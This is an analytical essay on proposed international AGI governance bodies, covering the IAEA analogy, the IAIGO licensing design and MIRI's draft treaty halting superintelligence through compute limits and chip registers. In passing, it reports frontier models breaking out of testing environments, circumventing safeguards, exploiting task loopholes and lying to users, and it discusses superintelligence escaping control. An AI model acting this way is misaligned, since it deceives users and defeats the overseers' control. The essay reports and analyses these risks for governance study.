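# Governing AGI through an international agency: who would decide, and how law could bind developers

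## What an international AGI agency would be

An international AGI agency would be a permanent body, with its own staff and powers, that states create by treaty to govern the most advanced artificial intelligence. None exists as of December 2026. Proposals for one have the treaty in common but differ in almost everything else. Some would have the agency only publish scientific assessments, while others would let it stop a company from training a model.

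AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, which matters to anyone who has to write one into law. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, speaks of "human-level cognitive abilities", and that leaves open whose abilities and at which tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so an American official who uses the phrase may mean an ordinary chatbot.)

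A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company or other organisation that trains such models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues remarked in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that the frontier models of one year were outdated and widely available the next. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Treaty designers are interested in compute because frontier training takes an enormous amount of it, in data centres large enough for outsiders to find. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and far more organisations could afford it.

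Ho and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, note that a small number of countries hold the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain behind it. So for now, a handful of developers decide what to train and when to release it, and they answer mainly to the governments of the countries where they work. A bad decision can harm people in other countries too. Someone on another continent can use a model to write malware or design a toxic chemical, and a state with strict rules remains exposed to whatever a laxer state permits. Governments also hesitate to regulate when they fear that a rival will pull ahead.

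Countries without their own frontier developer have a further problem. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, mid-sized economies must either adopt foreign systems and depend on states that could withhold them, or hold back and risk falling behind for good.

Some rules about AI could remain national. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, would limit binding international rules to systems above a threshold of compute and capability, and to two dangers: people losing control of a frontier system, and someone using one for biological, military or computer attacks. This follows the model of bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest to national regulators.

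### How states create an agency

Governments negotiate and sign a treaty, but signing does not yet bind them to it. Each state then ratifies the treaty by completing the approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and depositing a document that makes it a party. Once enough states have ratified it, the treaty takes effect, creating the agency's organs and giving them their powers.

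Nearly everyone in this debate cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Its founding treaty, the IAEA's Statute, opened for signature on 26 October 1956. The Statute needed eighteen ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, evidently because the drafters thought an atomic agency would be of little use without atomic powers as members. It took effect on 29 July 1957.

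All members sit in the agency's General Conference, which meets once a year, admits new members and approves the budget. A smaller Board of Governors, now 35 states, runs the agency between those meetings, and some of its seats go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology. A Director General heads a technical staff of about 2,500 below the Board. Staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. AI developers would surely want the same secrecy rule in any treaty that let inspectors into their facilities.

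Changing the design is slow. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, each through its own constitutional process, and a member that dislikes the result may leave. The IAEA's authority to inspect took forty years to develop. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, trace it from the agency's founding in 1957 through a first safeguards document in 1961 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 to an Additional Protocol in 1997 that strengthened verification. They add that such a gradual process might be too slow for AI.

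### Setting rules, verifying and enforcing

Calls for "an IAEA for AI" tend to run together three jobs, and the real IAEA does them with very different degrees of authority.

The agency sets safety standards, which apply to its own operations and to projects that use materials or help it has supplied. They apply to anything else only if a state asks for them, so even excellent standards can bind almost nobody.

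Verification, which means checking that a party is keeping to the rules, is the IAEA's strongest function. Where safeguards apply, the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone who works with the relevant materials. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* explains that each state accepts inspection through a binding agreement separate from membership of the agency. By May 2023, 182 states had concluded comprehensive agreements, most of them as non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT or to treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises are not required to conclude comprehensive agreements, and the IAEA inspects there under voluntary offers. The work is mostly accounting. In 2023, on the IAEA's own figures, inspectors carried out 3,136 verifications in the field over 14,302 days, and the agency maintained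 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites.

Ho and colleagues set out a range of checks that an international AI agency could rely on. In the least intrusive, states or developers report on themselves, as states do under the Paris climate agreement. In the middle of the range, the agency examines whether each country has adopted adequate regulations and applies them, roughly as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. In the most intrusive, inspectors detect and visit large data centres. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive schemes.

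Verification does not strictly require an agency either. According to a second paper from the Alva Myrdal Centre, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, with Soviet inspectors posted at a plant in Utah.

Enforcement means imposing consequences on a state or company that breaks the rules, and the IAEA has little power to do this. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does nothing, the agency can cut off assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend the state's membership rights. It cannot fine anyone or send troops. Its inspectors can also lose access altogether, as in Iran, where the IAEA stopped all field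 verification in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

Some AI proposals would use trade to put stronger pressure on countries. Maas and Villalobos describe a plan by Robert Trager and others for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and against products whose supply chains included AI from them. The precedent is aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from places that lack ICAO certification.

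Official requests have so far stopped short of asking for enforcement powers. In September 2026, leaders and foreign ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which extra duties begin. Neither the United States nor China was an original signatory. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such a framework might or might not include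 an agency.

### The functions people have proposed

The idea has a nuclear precedent that went much further than the IAEA. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, an international authority would have controlled nuclear raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

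In 2018 France and Canada made an early and modest official proposal for AI, a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that in spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea.

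That summer, Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that international institutions could perform. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They rated monitoring as clearly useful for managing rivalry between states, but only as a "maybe" for making development safe. They grouped the functions into four possible institutions and had doubts about each. For instance, a standard-setting body might work too slowly to keep up with the technology, and a joint safety project might draw scarce researchers away from the developers that need them.

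Maas and Villalobos cast the net wider. Their review covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models by function.

| Function | Precedents often cited | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | The IPCC followed almost two decades of joint scientific assessment; AI risk has no such base |
| Building political consensus and norms | G7, OECD, climate conferences | A broad membership may agree only on the lowest common denominator |
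| Coordinating policy and regulation | ICAO, International Maritime Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | IAEA | Inspectors cannot safeguard AI in the way they safeguard nuclear material |
| Stabilising and responding to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Once a dangerous system is in use, a response may come too late |
| Joint research | CERN, International Space Station | Models may leak |
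| Distributing benefits and access | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Access may spread dangerous capabilities |

An agency can combine these functions. The Multilateral AGI Consortium, one of the joint-research proposals in the review, would run the world's only advanced AI facility while a global moratorium kept everyone else below a compute limit. This arrangement is similar to the Baruch Plan.

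Four existing bodies recur in the debate as shorthand for whole designs:

- The IAEA stands for inspection: states keep their own programmes and outsiders check them.
- CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, stands for shared research, with member states jointly paying for machines that few would build alone.
- Intelsat, which began in 1964 under American leadership, stands for shared ownership: governments jointly owned and ran a satellite communications network until its privatisation in 2001.
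- The IPCC stands for shared knowledge, since it assesses published science for governments and leaves the policy to them.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports the common objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI is used throughout the economy, private companies build much of it, and it is hard to detect. She still defends the comparison, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That seems right, but it is a stronger reason to study the IAEA than to copy it.

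A new agency is only one route to international governance. Maas and Villalobos note that a jurisdiction with a large market can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, and that states can apply existing international law to AI or give existing organisations new tasks. The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping institutions to emerge, with no single body in charge.

### Five positions

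The present dispute comes down to five positions:

1. An agency should set safety standards for frontier AI and inspect against them, while development continues.
2. A treaty should forbid anyone to build superintelligence, and a treaty body should verify that nobody does.
3. A group of democracies should build AGI together in a joint project that they own and control.
4. Countries with frontier developers should bind them by national law first, and international rules should follow from that.
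5. There should be no global body with power over AI, because it would fail or because its power would itself be a danger.

An inspection agency and a halt to AGI development would need many of the same verification tools. Their supporters disagree about whether any amount of verification would make it safe to continue developing AGI. Those who want a joint project have to say which states could join, how much control each would get for its money, and what the states left out would do. Advocates of national law doubt that a treaty can come soon enough, and they have to explain what would stop a developer or a rival government from taking advantage of the strictest country's restraint. Opponents of a global body ask who would control it. The other camps face a similar question, because governments would hold the seats and citizens might have a say only through them.

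Other disagreements are more about fact than principle. Developers already write their own safety rules, and the agreement that company executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The case for an agency is weaker if companies keep such promises when the law doesn't require it. If they break them, the case depends largely on whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run, how a treaty between states would legally bind a private company, and whether the United States and China would accept either the inspections or the treaty.

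## The case for an agency that sets standards and inspects

Supporters of an inspecting agency want AI development to continue under common rules, with someone other than the developer checking compliance. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, published principles for leaders in September 2026. They wrote that the goal of international cooperation is to make AI safe, trustworthy and beneficial for everyone, "not to slow progress". They argue that no country can manage the risks alone because AI's capabilities cross borders, and that governments cannot leave their citizens' safety to the companies that build AI.

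Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, likewise called companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter on 14 September. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had recently announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning.

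Developers were among the first to ask for such a body. In spring 2023, three OpenAI founders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment (Klein and Patrick, 2024). It would have covered any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The Elders called for an international AI safety body in May 2023. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, Robinson, a former president of Ireland, repeated the request after the 2024 Seoul AI summit. She welcomed the cooperation between the United States and China in Seoul but objected that the commitments remained voluntary.

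A company gives up little by asking for a regulator that does not exist, so the 2023 proposal is weak evidence that developers would accept a real one. The Elders still see an opportunity, writing that some companies are "crying out for stronger governance of their own work" and that leaders should listen.

### The Norway-Finland Call

By autumn 2026, governments were making the request. Norway and Finland began the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and the text that the President of Finland posted on 21 September has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) Other leaders joined later, so reported counts differ. The first list includes Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain, France, Japan or India.

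The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
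3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and consider founding an international body that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

This commits nobody to much. The signatories want testing to be mandatory, but they address that request to companies. A company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, so mandatory testing requires a law.

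Setting standards is the easiest of the institution's three proposed tasks, since other bodies already do it. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, notes that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has catalogued over 880 AI-related standards. Such standards are generally voluntary. A new set would matter only if it covered frontier models and governments required developers to meet it.

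"Enable verification" is vague. It could mean sending inspectors into data centres or approving methods and evaluators that states then use themselves. The IAEA's Statute is much more specific about where inspectors may go.

The duty to convene states is the most original part. Experts would agree in advance on dangerous levels of ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without human help. If tests showed that a new model had reached one of these levels, governments would be convened. The signatories don't say what the thresholds are, who runs the tests or what the meeting could decide, so states might meet and disagree while the developer carried on. Even so, governments would all learn about a dangerous ability that otherwise only the developer, and perhaps its home government, would know about.

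### A full design: the International AI Governance Organization

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) answers most of the questions the Call leaves open. Joel Christoph, of the European University Institute, prepared the proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The IAIGO would be based on a treaty and operate under the UN. It would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, coordinate an international research programme, and oversee the deployment of AGI and the sharing of its benefits. Developers could continue only with permission, so the proposal is a form of licensing, which goes well beyond inspection on the IAEA model.

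The organisation would have four main organs:

| Organ | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | States, companies and civil society organisations | Sets direction, approves budgets, elects the Executive Council |
| Executive Council | Leading AI nations, company leaders, rotating members from other regions | Runs the organisation, enforces its rules, acts in emergencies |
| Scientific Advisory Board | Researchers, some of them from leading developers | Approves research proposals, designs safety tests |
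| Ethics and Equity Commission | Ethicists, social scientists, civil society leaders, representatives of marginalised communities | Writes ethical guidelines, plans the sharing of benefits |

A tribunal of nine judges would hear final appeals.

A country's votes in the Assembly would depend on its tier. A state with advanced AI would start with 100 votes, a middle-tier state with 50 and a bottom-tier state with 25. States in the upper two tiers would get extra votes, for technological contributions or for population. Companies and civil society would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of the weighted votes, and no member or coalition could exercise more than 40% of the total. Read literally, the 40% cap would stop the Assembly from deciding anything, because every majority is a coalition with more than 40%. Christoph presumably means to cap standing blocs, but a treaty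 would have to define what counts as a bloc.

A developer that wanted to build AGI would go through these steps:

1. The operator of the computing facility obtains a licence, and its hardware goes into a global registry.
2. The developer submits a research proposal that sets out its safety mechanisms, the ways the system might fail and a procedure for halting. The Scientific Advisory Board and the Ethics and Equity Commission both have to approve it.
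3. During development, specialist teams attack the system to find weaknesses. Inspectors visit high-risk facilities every quarter and others every year, and 30% of inspections come without warning.
4. Before deployment, the system has to pass a certification test and spend at least three months under observation.
5. After deployment, the developer keeps watching the system in real time and stays able to intervene.

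To be certified, a system would have to keep to its ethical constraints in more than 99.99% of 10,000 test scenarios, stay safe under 99% of adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make it misbehave) and obey every emergency shutdown command. These thresholds are oddly uneven, because a single failure in the ethics scenarios would disqualify a system, yet it could pass even if one attack in a hundred worked. Anyone who can query the model freely will soon find an attack that works.

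A worse problem is that the compute thresholds are too low. Christoph offers two as marks of AGI development: computing capacity above 10¹⁸ operations per second, and training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day.) A facility at the first threshold would reach the second in one day. The second is about 8.6 × 10²² operations in total, and by OpenAI's own figures, training GPT-3, which was nowhere near AGI, took more than three times as much in 2020. Unless the organisation raised this limit, it would spend much of its effort on systems that nobody fears. Christoph does want it to revise its criteria as the technology changes, but his example is of better algorithms that reach AGI with less compute, which would lower the limit further.

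The penalties are far heavier than the IAEA's. A developer that built AGI without permission, or deliberately evaded monitoring, would immediately lose access to compute. It could also face fines, trade restrictions on AI hardware and criminal prosecution. It would need 24 months of full compliance to get the restrictions lifted. In an emergency, the chair of the Executive Council and two deputy chairs could order the shutdown of a dangerous system or restrict compute worldwide. No one at the IAEA has comparable power, and the full Council would have to review its use within 48 hours.

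If a state refused to comply, the organisation would turn to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. One of the design's main selling points is that its Executive Council would decide by qualified majority, which Christoph chose because vetoes cause deadlock. But the United States and China can each veto Security Council measures, so the organisation would face the same deadlock if it had to act against either of them.

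Three funds would pay for the organisation:

- The Core Operations Fund would cover staff and routine monitoring. Member states would supply 70% of it, in proportion to their GDP and AI capacity. Company partnerships and investment returns would supply the rest.
- The Technology Development Fund would cover safety research and the compute-tracking system. Major AI powers and leading technology companies would contribute equally, with some further income from grants and licences.
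- The Global Equity Fund would support developing countries. Development banks would provide 40%, and developed countries and companies the remainder.

Companies would vote in the Assembly, sit on the Executive Council and help pay for the inspectors who watch them, whereas only governments hold seats on the IAEA's Board. Including companies makes sense because they have most of the expertise. But a regulator with this much industry money and this many industry seats could easily end up protecting the largest developers from smaller rivals.

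The plan runs for five to seven years, with the first two spent on the legal framework. The organisation would recruit staff and run pilot projects in years two to four, including a trial of compute monitoring at three data centres, and would be fully operational by year seven. If states began in January 2027, it would reach full operation around 2032 to 2034. If compute costs kept falling at the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, training a model of a given ability would become roughly 300 to 3,000 times cheaper during the setup period.

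### Precedent and self-interest

Powerful states would need a reason to join an organisation this ambitious, so Christoph offers them inducements. The United States and China might jointly lead the verification work, companies that complied could sell certified systems, and major powers would get preferential access to the organisation's research facilities. This preferential access fits badly with his promise to share the benefits of AGI fairly.

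In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in TIME on 17 September, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Both had backed a 2025 appeal for binding global safeguards by 2026. According to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*, that appeal named areas where bans could be essential, including self-replicating AI and the use of AI in nuclear command, but proposed no specific legal framework.

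The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be a better model for an AI agency than the IAEA. Private companies make most chemicals as ordinary commercial goods, and some can be used in either pesticides or weapons. The chemical weapons treaty bans the weapons and has OPCW inspectors visit commercial plants, but otherwise leaves the industry free to do business. Supporters of an AI agency want roughly the same arrangement for developers.

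In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the legal site Just Security in November 2026, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether they are right depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing ahead alone.

Game theorists have two standard models that could describe a race to build AGI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so an agreement to hold back collapses unless cheating is penalized. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only out of fear that it won't. Christoph has the stag hunt in mind. If he is right, reliable inspection might be nearly enough to sustain an agreement, because it would remove that fear. In a prisoner's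 dilemma, inspection would reveal cheating without removing the motive for it. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but a government has much less reason to cheat if it expects the winner to lose control of its own system.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, add that states can constrain how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Christoph's organisation also intervenes during development, whereas the testing in the Norway-Finland Call comes just before deployment. A practical advantage of regulating the process is that an auditor can check whether a developer ran the required tests without deciding whether the finished model counts as AGI.

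### What the UN has built so far

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a forum for discussion through resolution 79/325. Member states had committed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to creating both.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the research and report on it, much as the IPCC does for climate. *AI Has a New Global Referee* (Rondeaux, February 2026) discussed how governments and international organisations were still at an early stage of working out global governance. Despite that title, the panel cannot impose penalties as a referee can.

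The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It was the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 UN members, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. Participants discussed how to regulate a technology that was changing faster than the rules for it, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

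Neither the panel nor the dialogue can compel a state or a company to do anything. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only recommend policies to governments, and it cannot give the bodies it creates a power that it lacks. António Guterres's request of 23 November for a multilateral framework within a year has no legal force either. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that he is stepping down after a decade as Secretary-General, at a critical moment for AI governance. His deadline will fall in his successor's first year.

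The UN General Assembly can, however, open negotiations on a treaty that would bind the states that ratified it. In the open letter described in Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, signatories call for the Assembly to hold an emergency session on AGI. The session could not order a developer to stop, but it could start work on a treaty that might. The United States, which has refused to support a global body, would not be bound unless it ratified the treaty.

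### Is AI enough like uranium?

The main objection to an IAEA for AI is that AI is software. The IAEA can keep accounts of enriched uranium because it is scarce, takes a large plant to make, and cannot be copied. If a state diverts some of it, the accounts no longer balance. A trained model is a set of files. A thief can copy them without removing the originals, so an inspector who visits afterwards will find nothing missing. Christoph concedes that AGI would be harder to contain than nuclear material because it could spread across digital networks.

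AI is also general in its uses. Almost every AI capability has some innocent uses, unlike weapons-grade uranium, which has few. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note that researchers used AI made for discovering medicines to find 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX. Many of the others were new and predicted to be far more toxic than VX. An inspector who examined the software beforehand would have seen a medical tool.

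Defenders reply that the agency should watch the hardware. A frontier model may be easy to copy, but training one takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Christoph's registry would follow their sale, allocation and use. This is a good answer while frontier training stays expensive and concentrated. Tracking chips does nothing about a model that someone has already stolen or published, so the agency would also have to insist on strong security and make its decisions before release. Christoph is also inconsistent, since he writes elsewhere in the proposal that AGI development needs neither rare materials nor centralised facilities. If that is so, his registry would miss the projects that matter most.

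As for generality, defenders would leave most uses of AI outside the agency's remit. The signatories of the Call tie international action to capability thresholds, and ICT4Peace would confine binding rules to loss of control and a few catastrophic kinds of misuse. That makes the job manageable, but capability thresholds can give warning too late. Nuclear inspectors know in advance roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained. By the time a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, the model already exists. The test may also miss it, and the signatories warn that capable systems have circumvented testing safeguards. A compute threshold gives earlier warning, but it can be a poor guide to danger, as the GPT-3 example shows.

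A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, defends the comparison with the IAEA by arguing that AI has exposed the limits of national regulation, as nuclear technology did when states created that agency. According to the post, neither a patchwork of national laws nor voluntary promises by companies can close the gap. This defence is more convincing than one that relies on a likeness between models and uranium, but it supports only a dedicated institution of some kind and leaves open whether that institution should have inspectors.

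Emery-Xu and colleagues considered three regimes for AI: non-proliferation, verification and an international monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible, but that a variety of policies would bring large benefits under all three. This is probably true of some of what the Call's signatories want. Shared incident reports and evaluators whom several governments trust would be useful to an inspectorate, a monopoly, and governments that never agreed on either.

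## The case for a treaty body that halts superintelligence

Inspectors can enforce a safety standard only if somebody knows what a safe system looks like. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, think that nobody knows this for superintelligence, so they want governments to stop its development before trying to regulate it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that nobody, including "regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values, which means making it reliably pursue what people want.

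Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control, and humanity might not survive that.
2. Nobody can reliably tell a safe system from an unsafe one while there is still time to correct a mistake.
3. One such system is enough to cause the disaster, whoever builds it.
4. If one country stops alone, others will carry on.

Therefore all countries must halt together, until researchers can build such a system safely and show that they can.

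The argument relies most on the risk that developers would lose control of a superintelligence. Training sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still fail at easier versions of the problem: users can trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The group argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, without trying to prove that a superintelligence would turn out badly. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

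The case for a halt depends a good deal on how likely catastrophe is. MIRI (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, a halt is worth almost any sacrifice. If the risk is 10%, governments would still have strong reasons to stop, but they would also want to know what benefits they were giving up and how likely the treaty was to work.

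The halt has to come before training because a dangerous model would be very hard to get rid of. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to watch small clusters everywhere instead of a limited number of large sites.

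Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers, "Not if they understand the threat." That is probably true of a government that fully accepts the first premise. But a government that puts the risk at 1%, or thinks its own engineers are more careful than everyone else's, could understand the argument and still refuse.

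Some developers hope to save time by having early AGI systems do the research needed to align later ones. Scher and colleagues reply that people would first have to trust those systems or keep them under control, and that systems capable enough to solve the problem quickly would themselves be more dangerous. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on the plan. But decades of slower work might not solve the problem either, and Scher and colleagues don't promise that it would.

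### What the agreement would forbid

The text has fifteen articles. Under Article I, each party agrees not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from building it. Article III puts the United States and China in charge, each with a veto, and creates a technical body under them.

Article IV limits training. A separate, lower limit applies to post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

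| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer hands over code and data for review; American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing | About a week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

The upper limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Like Christoph's threshold, it would cover systems that nobody fears. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows where the danger begins and they want a margin for better algorithms. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and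 self-driving cars.

Article V would require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to be in a facility that its government had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register, which they would then update at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

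Someone who stayed just within the unregistered size could still try to train a forbidden model. With low-precision arithmetic and the chips working at half their maximum speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, one H100 performs about 0.989 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. So 16 of them would reach the limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

Few people would wait two years for a model that would be outdated by then. The post-training limit is much easier to break. The same 16 chips would exceed it in about 73 days, so a small group could download a strong open model and illegally improve it without owning any hardware that had to be registered. The technical body could lower the registration threshold to, say, eight chips, but Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find.

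Articles VI and VII extend the controls to new chips and how people use them. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Chip owners in member countries could keep running existing models under supervision, but would have to switch off their chips if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

The later articles cover violations and withdrawal. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. Inspectors could demand access to a suspect site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop a superintelligence project, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. A state would have to give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and during that time it would have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and chip-making equipment.

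### The earlier draft and its agency

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) that looks much more like the IAEA. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". Both texts set the same compute limits and 16-chip line, but the later one adds the limit on memory, which makes it harder to split a large training run among small clusters. Most of the other changes concern who does the work and how much they may forbid.

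| | ISIA draft | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An agency in which every party has a vote | A council that initially consists of the United States and China |
| Who inspects | The agency | Member states, coordinated by the technical body |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved after 30 days if the agency does not respond, though it can take longer | Only with written approval, and only with techniques from an approved list |
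| Information about declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |
| Restricted research | Any improvement to frontier methods, and all research into AI other than machine learning | Research that materially advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification |

So the fuller of the two drafts gives up much of the agency. Scher and colleagues explain that the United States and China lead in AI and that each would insist on checking the other itself. This is realistic and probably makes the agreement easier for both governments to accept, but it also gives them remarkable power over everyone else. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a fairly small model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom could refuse.

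The revised research rules are an improvement. The earlier wording would have restricted the work of a graduate student who made a frontier model slightly cheaper to run. The later text protects work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

### Who wants a ban

The idea has support well beyond MIRI. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. However, signing a statement takes little effort, and this one does not mention chip registers or inspectors.

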